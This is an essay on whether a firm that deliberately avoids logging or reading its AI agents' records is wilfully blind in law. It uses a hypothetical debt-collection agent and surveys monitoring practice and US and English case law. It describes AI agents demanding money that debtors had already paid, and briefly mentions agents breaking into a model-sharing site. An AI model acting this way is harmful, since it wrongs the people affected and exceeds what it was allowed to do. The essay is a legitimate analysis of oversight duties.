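# Deliberately not monitoring AI agents as a form of culpable ignorance

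## Wilful blindness and the monitoring of AI agents

Under the legal doctrine of wilful blindness, courts treat a person who suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it as knowing that fact. The best-known defendants are drug couriers who deliberately did not open the suitcase they were carrying. The same problem arises for companies that run AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending messages, running code or moving money with little step-by-step human direction. These companies can choose how much of an agent's conduct to record and how much of the record to read. It is an open question whether a company that chooses to see very little is wilfully blind, careless or not at fault. The answer depends largely on which law the agent's conduct breaks and what a person must have known to break it.

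In a hypothetical case, a firm that collects overdue bills for landlords and clinics uses an AI agent to call debtors, negotiate and take card payments. The software can save a transcript of each call. In the second month, a supervisor reads a dozen transcripts and finds two in which the agent demanded money that the debtor had already paid. She tells the operations director, who replies that recoveries are up by a third, that he does not want to see the transcripts, and that the vendor should stop saving them. By the end of the year, several thousand people have paid debts they did not owe. The director says, truthfully, that he never read a transcript and could not have named any of those people.

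The agent's mistake, at least, resembles a real case. Futurism, retelling a 2026 Wired report, described how an AI voice agent named Eve pursued a Seattle man over a $266 debt to a former landlord that he had disputed and already settled.

### Agents, deployers and developers

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) describes agents as systems that combine a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) with tools, memory and reasoning to carry out multi-step tasks autonomously. For example, a chatbot that can issue refunds, rather than only explain the refund policy, is an agent in this sense.

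Agents vary a good deal in how far they run on their own. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68 percent of the agents in use took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent took fewer than five. The survey responses date from 2025, and these limits have probably loosened since.

The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, here the collection firm. The developer is the organisation that builds the model or system. Often there is a vendor between them, which packages a developer's model as a product for some line of business. One company can be both deployer and developer, as OpenAI was when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. More commonly the roles are separate. Seventeen of the 20 deployments that Pan and colleagues studied through interviews ran on closed models, whose inner workings only the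 developer can examine. A deployer using a closed model cannot learn much by inspecting it, but can learn a lot by looking at what the agent did.

### Logging, evaluation and incident review

Monitoring, as an umbrella word, covers three activities, and a deployer can neglect any of them separately.

Logging means recording what an agent was told, what it did and which tools it used. The collection firm would log the call transcript, the debt record the agent looked up and the card payment it took. Evaluation means testing an agent, before or during use, for errors and harmful conduct. The firm could give the agent a hundred accounts it knows are settled and count how often the agent still asks for money. Incident review means finding out what happened and why after a complaint, an alert or a failure. A call from a debtor whose bank statement shows the debt was paid is an incident, even if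 the firm doesn't treat it as one.

Of the three, logging supports the others most. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) defines log analysis as the systematic tracking and analysis of an agent's inputs, execution and outputs. It argues that a test score is useful only if it reflects what the agent can do, if that ability carries over to real use, and if the test reveals dangerous behaviour. Checking any of these conditions requires reading the record of what the agent did. An agent might pass the test of a hundred settled accounts because the test records carry a "paid" label that the live records lack, and the score alone would not reveal this. The paper does not call log analysis sufficient, which seems right, since a firm can keep perfect logs and never open them. But when the director in the example stopped transcripts from being saved, he also made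 later evaluations harder to interpret and left incident review with little evidence except the debtor's word.

### The ladder of fault

Not looking is seldom an offence in itself. Under the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute adopted in 1962 as a model for state criminal law, failing to act is a crime only where the offence expressly covers omissions or another law imposes a duty to act. The collection firm's wrongful act was demanding money that people did not owe. The missing transcripts matter because they bear on the firm's state of mind when it did so, and the law treats some states of mind as more culpable than others.

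| Level of fault | What a prosecutor or plaintiff must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The defendant's conscious object was the conduct or its result | A manager sets the agent to ring a debtor forty times a day in order to wear him down |
| Knowledge | The defendant was aware of the fact, or practically certain of the result | The manager knows that the debtor has paid and lets the agent go on demanding the money |
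| Recklessness | The defendant consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk | The manager knows that the payment records run weeks behind and lets the agent call from them anyway |
| Negligence | The defendant failed to take reasonable care, whatever he actually knew | The manager never asks how old the records are, though a careful collector would |
| Strict liability | The harm or breach occurred; knowledge and care are irrelevant | The firm must repay the debtor although it checked everything it could |

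The first four levels follow the Code, with one adjustment to negligence. The Code requires a gross departure from reasonable care for criminal negligence, while an ordinary civil suit requires only a lack of reasonable care.

The difference between one level of culpability and the next can add years to a prison sentence. In *Borden v. United States* (2021), reproduced by FindLaw, the Supreme Court held that a conviction for reckless assault was not a "violent felony" under a statute that changes the sentence for illegal gun possession from a maximum of ten years to a minimum of fifteen. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for four justices, used the example of a driver who steers straight at a neighbour he hates to illustrate purpose, and that of a getaway driver who sees a pedestrian ahead and keeps going, although he would prefer a clear road, to illustrate knowledge. The ALI Adviser's *U.S.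 Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* summarises the opinion as saying that knowledge requires awareness that a result is practically certain, whatever the person wants. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting, gave the example of a reckless driver who takes a residential street at 80 miles an hour and paralyses a child he never meant to hit.

The *Fair Debt Collection Practices Act* uses several levels of fault. A collector may not make a phone ring repeatedly "with intent to annoy, abuse, or harass", which is a purpose standard. A collector who "knows" that a lawyer represents the debtor must generally deal with the lawyer, and not knowing the lawyer's name is no excuse if the collector could readily have found it out. The Act also forbids passing on credit information "which is known or which should be known to be false", so carelessness is enough for that violation. A collector who fails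 to comply with any provision is civilly liable.

That last rule comes close to strict liability, but it has an exception that matters to firms running agents. Under the codified text on GovInfo, the US government's publishing site, a collector can escape liability but must prove that the violation was unintentional and resulted from a genuine error, despite procedures "reasonably adapted to avoid any such error". A firm could support this defence with evidence that it had sampled its transcripts and corrected its payment records, but the director in the example had given an instruction to stop saving transcripts.

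### Why ignorance works against knowledge

Under the *Model Penal Code*, ignorance of a fact is a defence when it negates the state of mind that the offence requires. In principle this could help a defendant charged with any offence except one of strict liability, but in practice it matters mostly when the offence requires knowledge. A person who wants a result seldom needs to avoid learning about it. Recklessness requires only awareness of a risk, and someone who takes trouble not to look is usually aware of one, since otherwise he would have no reason to avoid looking. For negligence, the failure to find out may itself make the defendant liable. When an offence requires knowledge, however, a person can suspect that a fact is true, avoid checking, and so lack the required awareness.

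A New York credit-reporting case, with facts similar to those of an unread log, shows the difference. A consumer disputed a debt with the credit bureaus six times. Each time, investigators acting for Celtic Bank checked the payment history and confirmed the debt without reading the account notes. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New York Federal Court Finds Failure to Review Account Notes* (2024), the court held that Celtic had not knowingly violated the statute, because it was not consciously aware that its way of investigating would result in a violation. But a jury could find that relying on payment history alone meant accepting a substantial risk of a violation, so the recklessness claim survived. Recklessness was enough for a wilful violation under that statute. If the statute had required knowledge, the bank would have won at that stage.

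Wilful blindness narrows this gap. Roughly, it lets a court treat a defendant as knowing a fact if he believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The doctrine would have fit Celtic poorly, because the judge saw no evidence that it deliberately tried to escape its duties, and the bank did investigate to some extent. The case against the operations director seems much stronger, since he had heard about two bad calls before he gave his order. But two bad calls out of a dozen might leave him suspecting a problem without believing that any particular debt was false.

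Wilful blindness matters fairly often in criminal law. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a practitioners' guide to criminal liability for generative AI, notes that most ordinary criminal statutes require proof that the defendant acted knowingly, and lists wilful blindness among the ways to prove it. But under the Code, recklessness is enough when an offence does not specify the required state of mind.

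The same guide suggests that AI makes knowledge harder to prove, because models can respond differently to identical inputs and surprise even their makers. This is a fair point about any single output, but a weaker one when the deployer has logs. Nobody could have predicted which debtor the agent would wrongly bill, but a manager who read a thousand transcripts and found forty wrongful demands could estimate how many the next thousand would contain. Not reading the transcripts lets the manager keep claiming that the errors are unpredictable.

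Prior warnings also matter in the recklessness cases that Just Security collects. A California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller after her dogs killed a neighbour. The dogs had threatened people or other animals, or got out of control, about 30 times before, and people had repeatedly told her to muzzle and train them. But warnings do not guarantee a conviction. Indiana prosecutors argued that Ford's executives knew of the Pinto's fuel-tank defect and put cost savings first, and the jury acquitted the company of reckless homicide. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and instead charged the backup driver, who had been distracted.

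### What monitoring costs, and how common it is

A firm can monitor an agent without reading every transcript. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had a second AI model score its confidence in each of the agent's responses. A human expert then reviewed the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Working out what a correct answer looks like takes more work. In regulated fields, where public test data are scarce, teams reported spending months collecting and labelling examples. For some agents, teams also find out late whether a response was right. One team whose agent prepared insurance approvals learned of mistakes through financial losses or delays to patients.

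The evidence that monitoring is worth the expense is weaker than vendors of monitoring tools imply. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of academic and industry literature, found considerably more evidence that monitoring detects technical problems than that it improves business outcomes. One vendor in the review advertises more than 4,000 teams as users and another more than 10 billion monitored model outputs, but neither figure measures whether monitoring works. The weaker evidence on business outcomes hurts a plaintiff who must prove that monitoring would have prevented the harm, because the firm might have seen the alert and carried on. It matters less for proving knowledge, where the issue is what the firm would have found out.

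The best broad figures on current practice come from ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, which polled more than 3,400 people in audit, governance, cybersecurity and related jobs. Thirty-six percent said that humans approve most AI-generated actions before execution, 26 percent that humans review selected decisions or patterns afterwards, and 11 percent that people step in only when something alerts them. Another 20 percent did not know how humans oversaw AI decisions where they worked, even though their own work is oversight. Only 43 percent were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leadership or regulators. In the fuller results, ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 39 percent did not know whether their organisation had a documented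 process for shutting down or overriding an AI system. ISACA sells training in AI audit, so it has some interest in finding gaps, and its questions concern AI generally, so the figures for agents alone could differ.

Agent developers give a more favourable picture. Of the 31 who answered the relevant question from Pan and colleagues, 74 percent relied on human checking of outputs and 52 percent used another model as a judge, often together with human checking. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no formal benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with known right answers, and instead used user feedback, live comparisons between versions and production monitoring. The sample is small and came largely through the researchers' professional networks and events for people who build agents, and teams with something to hide probably declined to take part.

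Automated checks may also be replacing human review, though the evidence is shaky. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported on a survey by the trade publication VentureBeat of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August 2026, 56 percent either already let agents make certain changes to live systems based on automated evaluation alone or were building towards it within a year, down from 75 percent in July. A 19-point fall in one month seems more likely to reflect a change in who answered than in how companies work. These firms are also not necessarily avoiding knowledge of what their agents do, since an automated evaluation is still monitoring if somebody acts on the result.

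None of the surveys asked whether a firm had chosen not to know what its agents were doing. The closest evidence comes from Pan and colleagues, who asked practitioners for their main concern in developing agents. Core technical performance was chosen by 38 percent, compliance by 17 percent and governance by 3 percent. Judging by these answers, most unmonitored agents probably belong to firms that were focused on other priorities. A prosecutor alleging wilful blindness would need to find a firm whose director had been told about the calls.

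## The legal test, from drug couriers to eBay

The test that such a prosecutor would have to meet developed in criminal cases, many of them about drugs, and took its present form in a patent dispute over a deep fryer. It requires that the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided learning of it. The second requirement causes most of the difficulty, because a person who wants to stay ignorant can often do so by doing nothing. Companies raise a further problem because they may know that something is going wrong somewhere in their business without knowing where.

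### The car from Tijuana

The leading drug case is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Jewell and a friend were in a Tijuana bar when a stranger who gave his name only as Ray offered to sell them marijuana. When they declined, he offered $100 to anyone who would drive a car across the border. The friend refused because the offer didn't sound right, but Jewell accepted. He later told a drug enforcement agent that he had thought there was probably something illegal in the car. He had looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, found nothing, and assumed that the border officers would find nothing either. He had also noticed an empty space in the trunk but had not investigated it. Customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the trunk and the rear seat.

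The drug statutes required Jewell to have acted "knowingly or intentionally", and he testified that he did not know about the marijuana. His lawyer asked the trial judge to tell the jury that it could convict only if Jewell knew the drugs were there. The judge refused and instructed the jurors that they could convict Jewell even if he was unaware of the marijuana, so long as his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. Nine of the thirteen judges who heard the appeal upheld the conviction.

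Judge James Browning, writing for the majority, gave two main reasons. The first was that deliberate ignorance is morally as culpable as positive knowledge, a premise that philosophers and experimenters have since disputed. The second was that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are less than certain of. He also argued that many couriers can truthfully testify that they never had positive knowledge of their load, so if the statute required it, a jury could convict them only by misjudging their honesty or ignoring the law.

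The majority relied on section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code. Under that section, a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. The section does not require that he avoided finding out, so a courier who is nearly sure that the trunk holds drugs has knowledge whether he refused to look, forgot to look or had no key. A courier who actually believes that the trunk holds no drugs does not have knowledge, however unreasonable his belief.

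The Code's drafters limited the rule to existing facts, such as what is in a trunk. The Code keeps its ordinary test of practical certainty for the results of a defendant's conduct, which are still in the future when he acts. So if someone sets a process running and leaves it alone, the rule can apply to what the process has already done, but not to harm it may do later.

Anthony Kennedy, then a circuit judge, dissented with three colleagues. He accepted the Code's definition of knowledge but thought the jury instruction fell short of it in three ways. First, it did not mention high probability. Kennedy imagined a child on holiday in Mexico whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package. The child may decide to carry it home without learning what is inside, but he is innocent unless he is aware that it very probably contains drugs. Second, the instruction did not tell jurors that they could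 not convict a man who actually believed the car contained no drugs. Third, and Kennedy considered this the worst flaw, it allowed them to convict someone they had found to be ignorant, when the statute required knowledge.

Kennedy also objected more generally that the doctrine gave too much weight to sight. The traditional example is an innkeeper who stays out of his back room to avoid seeing the gambling he believes is going on there. Kennedy pointed out that knowledge gained by deduction is also actual knowledge. On this view, a jury could find that the innkeeper knew about the gambling without relying on a special doctrine.

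Kennedy's first two objections have largely prevailed. Even the majority conceded that the jurors should have heard about high probability and actual belief, though it did not think the omission serious enough to overturn the verdict. The Ninth Circuit's current model instruction, *Deliberate Ignorance*, includes both and bars jurors from finding knowledge if the defendant was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish". The third objection, that willful blindness cannot substitute for knowledge, arose again 35 years later, when Kennedy was on the Supreme Court.

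### The copied fryer

SEB, a French maker of home appliances, held a US patent on a deep fryer whose outer surfaces stayed cool during cooking. In 1997 an American competitor, Sunbeam, asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no US patent markings, and copied everything but its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether it could legally sell the design, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer failed to find SEB's patent and wrote a letter clearing the fryer. Sunbeam undercut SEB with it, and SEB sued Sunbeam. Pentalpha learned of the suit in April 1998 and went on to sell the fryers to two more retailers.

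In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), named after Pentalpha's parent company, the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether Pentalpha was liable for inducing its customers to infringe the patent. The Court held that inducement requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe. SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent before April 1998. The appeals court had found it enough that Pentalpha "deliberately disregarded a known risk" of a patent, which it called a form of actual knowledge.

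Justice Samuel Alito, writing for eight justices, rejected that standard but upheld the verdict on the ground of wilful blindness. He noted that the doctrine had been familiar in English law since the nineteenth century, and that nearly every federal appeals court had adopted it in criminal cases. He drew two requirements from their decisions. The defendant must subjectively believe that a fact is highly probable, and he must take "deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact".

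In Alito's account, both requirements distinguish wilful blindness from recklessness, which requires only awareness of a substantial risk, and from negligence, which doesn't require awareness of any risk. The appeals court's standard was too weak on both counts, because a "known risk" can be well below a high probability, and a person can be indifferent to a risk without actively trying to avoid learning more. If Pentalpha had designed its own fryer, knowing that competitors often patent their designs, and had skipped the patent search to save money, that might well have been reckless, but it would not have been wilful blindness. If nobody at the company had thought about patents, it would at most have been negligent.

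The actual evidence against Pentalpha was much stronger. The company had researched the market and knew that SEB's fryer was selling well. Its chief executive, John Sham, was a named inventor on many US patents and knew that products made for sale abroad usually carry no US patent markings. Alito gave most weight to Pentalpha's failure to tell its lawyer that it had copied SEB's fryer. He could think of no reason for withholding this except "to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability" for use in a later lawsuit. When asked at trial whether the lawyer would have done better had he known about the copying, Sham answered only that patent searches are not easy and that he hired lawyers to do them for that reason.

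Kennedy dissented again, this time alone. "Willful blindness is not knowledge", he wrote, and judges should not widen a statute by analogy. He doubted that the two are always equally blameworthy, and gave the example of a defence lawyer who avoids learning that his client is lying on the stand. He also thought the doctrine unnecessary in this case, because a jury could take the same facts as evidence that Pentalpha actually knew. Finally, he objected that the Court seemed to be accepting wilful blindness as a substitute for knowledge in every federal crime that requires it, even though this was a civil case and the Court had heard nothing from criminal defence lawyers. He was right at least about the effect, since several appeals courts have applied the *Global-Tech* definition to criminal defendants.

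The *Global-Tech* definition is, though, more generous to defendants than the Code's in one respect. Someone who is nearly certain of a fact and never checks it has knowledge under section 2.02(7), but may not under *Global-Tech*, because he has taken no action to avoid the truth.

### Failing to look

Whether an omission can count as a deliberate action is less clear than Alito's wording suggests. The fact he found most telling, Sham's silence towards the lawyer, was itself an omission, although it occurred while Pentalpha was commissioning a legal study. In a footnote listing appeals court decisions that agreed with his two requirements, Alito quoted an Eighth Circuit decision that treated ignorance as deliberate if a defendant had notice that crime was particularly likely and "intentionally failed to investigate". Yet he criticised the lower court for not requiring "active efforts". The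 best reading is probably that a real decision not to investigate can qualify, but the Court did not say so.

The most careful discussion of the point is in an older case, *United States v. Giovannetti* (1990), decided by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois. Nicholas Janis, a gambler, owned a small house outside Chicago. An acquaintance who took bets for an illegal gambling business asked to rent it for a recently divorced friend. The business then used the house for months to take bets by telephone. Janis was guilty of aiding the business only if he had known, when he rented out the house, what it would be used for. The trial judge gave the "ostrich" instruction, which allowed jurors to infer knowledge if Janis had a strong suspicion and shut his eyes for fear of what he would learn. The jury convicted him.

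On appeal, the government pointed out that the house stood a short way down a side street from the road Janis took to work every day, and that he could easily have driven past to see what was happening but never did. Judge Richard Posner answered that Janis had failed to display curiosity but "did nothing to prevent the truth from being communicated to him". The case would have been different if the house had stood on the main road and Janis had changed his route to avoid seeing it. Posner wrote that ostriches, at least as people imagine them, "are not merely careless birds"; they bury their heads. Janis had done nothing comparable, so the instruction could only have confused the jury, and the court ordered a new trial.

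Posner contrasted the landlord with a drug dealer who sometimes stayed away from the handover of the drugs and sometimes pretended to be busy under the hood of his car while it took place. Between the two, he put a defendant who avoids the truth only in his mind, such as a man who could hardly have failed to believe that some whisky was stolen but resolutely refused to find out for sure. Posner accepted that avoiding the truth this way can be enough, if the person has cut off his normal curiosity "by an effort of will".

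This concession makes the line between act and omission less useful than it first appears. A landlord who suppresses his curiosity drives straight to work, just as an incurious one does. In practice, the prosecution needs outward evidence that he suppressed it, such as a remark to a friend, a change of routine or an instruction to an employee not to pass something on. A firm that never kept records may leave no such evidence, unlike one that orders its records deleted.

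The Seventh Circuit applied the same requirement again in the case of Roberto Macias, a former immigrant smuggler accused of working for a drug cartel (Chicago Daily Law Bulletin, 2015). The court held that the ostrich instruction was an error because there was no evidence that he had actively avoided confirming his suspicions, and his criminal past and the suspicious circumstances could not substitute for that evidence.

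The Ninth Circuit has been more willing to treat a failure to investigate as deliberate ignorance. In *United States v. Heredia* (2007), Carmen Heredia was driving an aunt's car from Nogales to Tucson with her mother, her two children and another aunt. Agents at a checkpoint noticed a strong smell of perfume and found 349 pounds of marijuana in the trunk, surrounded by dryer sheets. Heredia admitted that she had suspected drugs, because her mother was nervous and was carrying a lot of cash despite having no job. Earlier, in Nogales, she had noticed a smell of detergent and had not believed her aunt's story about spilled fabric softener. But she said she became suspicious of drugs only after passing the last exit before the checkpoint, when stopping on the highway would have been dangerous.

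Heredia had driven on without asking, but she had not changed her route or hidden under a hood. The majority still thought a jury could find deliberate avoidance, because jurors might disbelieve her account of when she became suspicious or why she did not stop. Judge Alex Kozinski explained that a choice is not deliberate if it is made under coercion, in an emergency or without a meaningful alternative. This allows for a driver who cannot pull over, but it also implies that a person with strong suspicions and a safe chance to check them may have to take it. Janis had plenty of safe chances, since he passed the end of the street every day. The two courts therefore seem to be applying somewhat different rules, although Heredia's suspicions were stronger and better documented than his.

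### Reasons for not looking

The main dispute in *Heredia* was whether prosecutors must prove that the defendant stayed ignorant in order to have a defence if caught. Some earlier Ninth Circuit decisions and three other appeals courts had required proof of this motive, and Heredia asked for the same. Kozinski's majority refused, holding that suspicion and deliberately avoiding the truth are enough, whatever the reason.

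Judge Andrew Kleinfeld agreed that the conviction should stand, because Heredia had not raised this objection at trial, but he thought the majority had made a serious mistake. He argued that its rule would apparently make FedEx a felon. FedEx could open packages before accepting them, and it knows that, given its volume, it must sometimes carry drugs. It chooses not to look because inspection would take time and money and would offend customers. The rule would also apply to a man who puts his ageing hippie mother's suitcase in the car at Thanksgiving without searching it. Requiring that a defendant chose not to look in order to escape criminal responsibility would protect both.

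Judge Susan Graber, dissenting with three others, wanted to abandon the doctrine. Congress had used phrases like "having reasonable cause to believe" elsewhere in the same drug statute, so it could have punished suspicion here too. She also thought prosecutors could manage without the doctrine. If a husband comes home at one o'clock every Friday morning, will not look his wife in the eye and leaves lipstick-stained shirts in the laundry, the wife's friends will agree that she "knows", even if she never asks. This is essentially Kennedy's argument about the innkeeper.

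The dispute over motive matters to businesses because a company can nearly always find a respectable reason for not keeping or reading records, such as cost, privacy or speed. If the law requires proof that the company's motive was to avoid liability, that reason may be a complete defence when the jury believes it. If the law requires only deliberate avoidance of knowledge, the reason is irrelevant unless it left the company with no meaningful choice. *Global-Tech* supports the second view, though not conclusively. Alito did not list motive among the requirements, and he cited *Heredia*, including the page on which the Ninth Circuit dropped the motive requirement, as consistent with his test. But he relied on Sham's apparent motive as proof that the avoidance was deliberate. In most trials, evidence of motive will probably matter about as much whether or not the law formally requires it.

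### Nelson's telescope

English courts speak of "blind-eye knowledge". The leading case is the House of Lords' *Manifest Shipping Company Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Ltd* (2001), usually called *The Star Sea* after the cargo ship that caught fire in 1990. The crew used the carbon dioxide system too late and ineffectively, and the fire spread. Under the Marine Insurance Act 1906, insurers can refuse to pay for a loss caused by unseaworthiness if the owner knowingly sent the ship to sea in that state. The insurers argued that the owners had turned a blind eye to the master's incompetence and to defective dampers, not that they actually knew.

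The argument failed because nobody whose state of mind counted as the owners' had suspected either problem. Lord Clyde said that blind-eye knowledge requires a "conscious reason for blinding the eye", and at least a suspicion of a truth that the person does not want to know and refuses to investigate. Lord Scott, in a passage reproduced in the case digest *Manifest Shipping Co Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Co Ltd and Others*, recalled how Admiral Nelson put his telescope to his blind eye at the battle of Copenhagen to avoid seeing what he knew he would see. Lord Scott's rule is broader than the story, since it requires only a suspicion that certain facts may exist and a decision to take no step to confirm them.

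The English rule covers omissions more clearly than the American one, because deciding not to inquire is enough and the defendant need not take active steps to avoid learning the truth. It also seems to require a weaker belief, a suspicion that something "may" be so rather than a belief that it is highly probable. English judges compensate by requiring the suspicion to be about specific facts. Lord Scott warned that without this requirement, gross negligence would be treated as dishonesty whenever someone decided not to follow up a vague or speculative suspicion.

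The requirement defeated a claim against HSBC, which had held accounts for Stanford International Bank, a bank used to run a large Ponzi scheme. The liquidators alleged that HSBC had recklessly let its checks deteriorate until staff missed the warning signs. In the Court of Appeal's *Stanford International Bank v. HSBC* (2021), Sir Geoffrey Vos recounted why the trial judge had struck out the allegation that HSBC dishonestly assisted the fraud. The trial judge had written that "Simply being very bad at what you should be doing is not dishonesty", and that applied even if HSBC had ignored its own policies or developed a culture of not asking questions. The liquidators needed to plead that HSBC had a targeted suspicion of fraud and did not look because it did not want to know, and they had never done so.

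This allows a company to arrange things so that no one ever forms a definite suspicion. The liquidators similarly argued that the law should combine what different employees know, because otherwise firms benefit from scattering information among departments. The trial judge held that combining the knowledge of two innocent people cannot create a dishonest state of mind.

### General and specific knowledge

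Kleinfeld's FedEx example raises a problem that motive does not fully explain. Suppose a carrier handles a million parcels a month and one in ten thousand contains drugs. The carrier can expect about a hundred such parcels a month, so it can be almost certain that it is carrying drugs. Yet the probability that any given parcel contains drugs is only 0.01%. Whether the carrier is aware of a "high probability" depends on whether the relevant fact is "there are drugs somewhere in our trucks" or "there are drugs in this parcel". Kleinfeld remarked that such businesses are not knowingly transporting drugs "in any particular package".

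Lawyers distinguish general knowledge, which is awareness that a kind of wrong occurs, from specific knowledge, which is awareness of a particular instance. General knowledge grows with volume, so a large enough business will have it about almost every kind of wrong that can occur there. Specific knowledge requires something other than volume, such as a complaint, a tip or an inspection.

The best-known case on the distinction is *Tiffany Inc. v. eBay, Inc.* (2010), decided by the Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York. Tiffany, the jeweller, sued eBay because people were selling counterfeit Tiffany jewellery on its site. In trademark law, a company is liable for a customer's infringement if it keeps supplying its service to someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. eBay knew that many of the Tiffany goods on its site were counterfeit, but before anyone complained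 it did not know which listings were.

The federal trial court in Manhattan (S.D.N.Y.) had ruled for eBay in *Tiffany (NJ) Inc. et al v. eBay Inc.* (2008). eBay immediately removed any listing that Tiffany reported, but it refused to monitor the site itself and take down suspect Tiffany listings before they became public. The judge held that neither a reasonable expectation of counterfeits nor generalised knowledge of them obliged eBay to do so. The appeals court agreed. According to the headnotes reproduced by Justia, liability required contemporary knowledge of which particular listings were infringing or would infringe in the future.

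Alternatively, Tiffany argued that eBay had been wilfully blind. The appeals court held that a company with reason to suspect its users of infringement may not shield itself by looking the other way. But Secondary Trademark Infringement's *Summary and Analysis of Tiffany v. eBay* explains that eBay was not wilfully blind, because it had invested substantially in detecting and removing counterfeits, including through an internal policing system called a "fraud engine". eBay had not ignored the reports it received, and it had also searched for counterfeits itself.

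The case therefore protects an inattentive company less than its result suggests. General knowledge of counterfeiting did not by itself create a duty to search for it. But general suspicion seems to be enough to trigger the rule against wilful blindness, because the court referred to suspicion of "users" of the service rather than of a named seller. On that reading, a marketplace that knew counterfeits were common and then threw away complaints unread could not defend itself by saying that it never learned which listings were fake. Similarly, Posner's landlord need not drive down the side street but may not change his route to avoid it. It is uncertain how much deliberate avoidance would have made eBay liable, since it had done so little.

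eBay's general knowledge did matter to another of Tiffany's claims, that eBay had advertised Tiffany goods misleadingly. As Kasdan (2010), in *The 2nd Circuit Stance on Tiffany v. eBay*, reported, the appeals court held that this claim did not fail merely because eBay could not identify the fake listings or because other people controlled them. The advertisements were eBay's own statements, and knowing that many of the goods were often counterfeit bore on whether those statements were misleading. The same awareness was too vague to make eBay answerable for its sellers' wrongs and specific enough to count against it for its own.

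### When knowing is not enough

Two later Supreme Court decisions have made it harder to hold a company liable for the wrongs of others, even when it knows about them. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that allows suits against anyone who knowingly provides substantial assistance to an act of terrorism. They alleged that the companies had known for years that the group was using their platforms and had done too little to remove it. The Court unanimously ruled against the relatives because the companies had offered the group the same services as everyone else and had no special connection to the attack. It held that failing to stop bad users, even known ones, was not conscious and culpable participation in what those users did.

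Posner had already illustrated the principle in *Giovannetti* with a stationer who sells an address book to a woman he knows to be a prostitute. The stationer gives her some help, but he is not an accomplice, because he has no stake in her business and she could easily buy the book elsewhere. Janis's house was different because an illegal betting operation needs premises, and a landlord who knowingly provides them makes a real contribution to it. By the same reasoning, *Taamneh* leaves room for liability where the assistance is more deliberate or more closely tied to a particular wrong.

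*Cox v. Sony* (2026) went further in copyright law. Music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve subscribers after repeated notices that their accounts were being used to pirate songs. A jury awarded $1 billion. An appeals court set that sum aside but left Cox liable for contributing to the infringement. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a provider is liable for contributing only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, which a plaintiff can show by proving that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. Supplying a general service while knowing that some customers will misuse it is not enough. Trademark law has its own precedents, so the rule applied to eBay still stands, but specific notices now create less legal risk for a company in Cox's position than they did for eBay.

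These decisions limit the reach of wilful blindness, because treating a defendant as knowing makes no difference if actual knowledge would not make him liable. An internet provider that discarded its piracy notices unread would be no worse off in a copyright suit than Cox, which received them and did little. The limit applies only when a defendant is sued over someone else's wrong. It does not protect a company sued over its own demands, statements or sales, and what an AI agent does on its deployer's behalf is more naturally described as the deployer's own conduct.

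## Banks that did not watch payments or keep messages

Unlike eBay or Cox, a US bank has a legal duty to watch what its customers do. The Bank Secrecy Act, the main federal law against money laundering, requires banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 and to run a programme for detecting suspicious payments. A bank that does not monitor payments can therefore commit an offence even if it never learns of any particular crime. Prosecutors usually still have to prove the bank's state of mind, which is difficult when thousands of employees each know only some of the relevant facts.

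### Thirty-one cash withdrawals

The best-known case on a bank's state of mind is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), in which Judge Hugh Bownes wrote for the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a regular customer, James McDonough, made out two to four checks to cash, each for less than $10,000, and presented them together to one teller, who handed him a single sum of more than $10,000. The bank had to report each withdrawal within 15 days, but it reported none until May 1985, shortly after receiving a grand jury subpoena.

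The court rejected the bank's argument that several small checks were several small transactions, because the regulation defined a transaction by the physical transfer of cash, and McDonough received his cash all at once. But failing to report was a crime only if the bank did it wilfully, meaning that it knew of the reporting rule and specifically intended to break the law. The jury acquitted McDonough, as well as two head tellers charged with aiding the failures to report, but convicted the bank on all 31 remaining counts.

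The trial judge's instructions help to explain how a bank could be guilty when the individuals on trial were not. She told the jurors they could find that the bank knew of the reporting rule if any one employee knew it, or by adding up what different employees knew, which is the theory of collective knowledge. If employee A knew one part of the rule, B another and C a third, she said, "the bank knows them all".

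She also told the jurors they could find that the bank acted wilfully if an employee had wilfully failed to file a report, or if the bank as a whole had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its obligations. To decide whether the bank had been indifferent, they were to consider what it had done to teach its employees the law and check that they followed it, how it had responded to information about the problem, and whether it had carried out its own policies.

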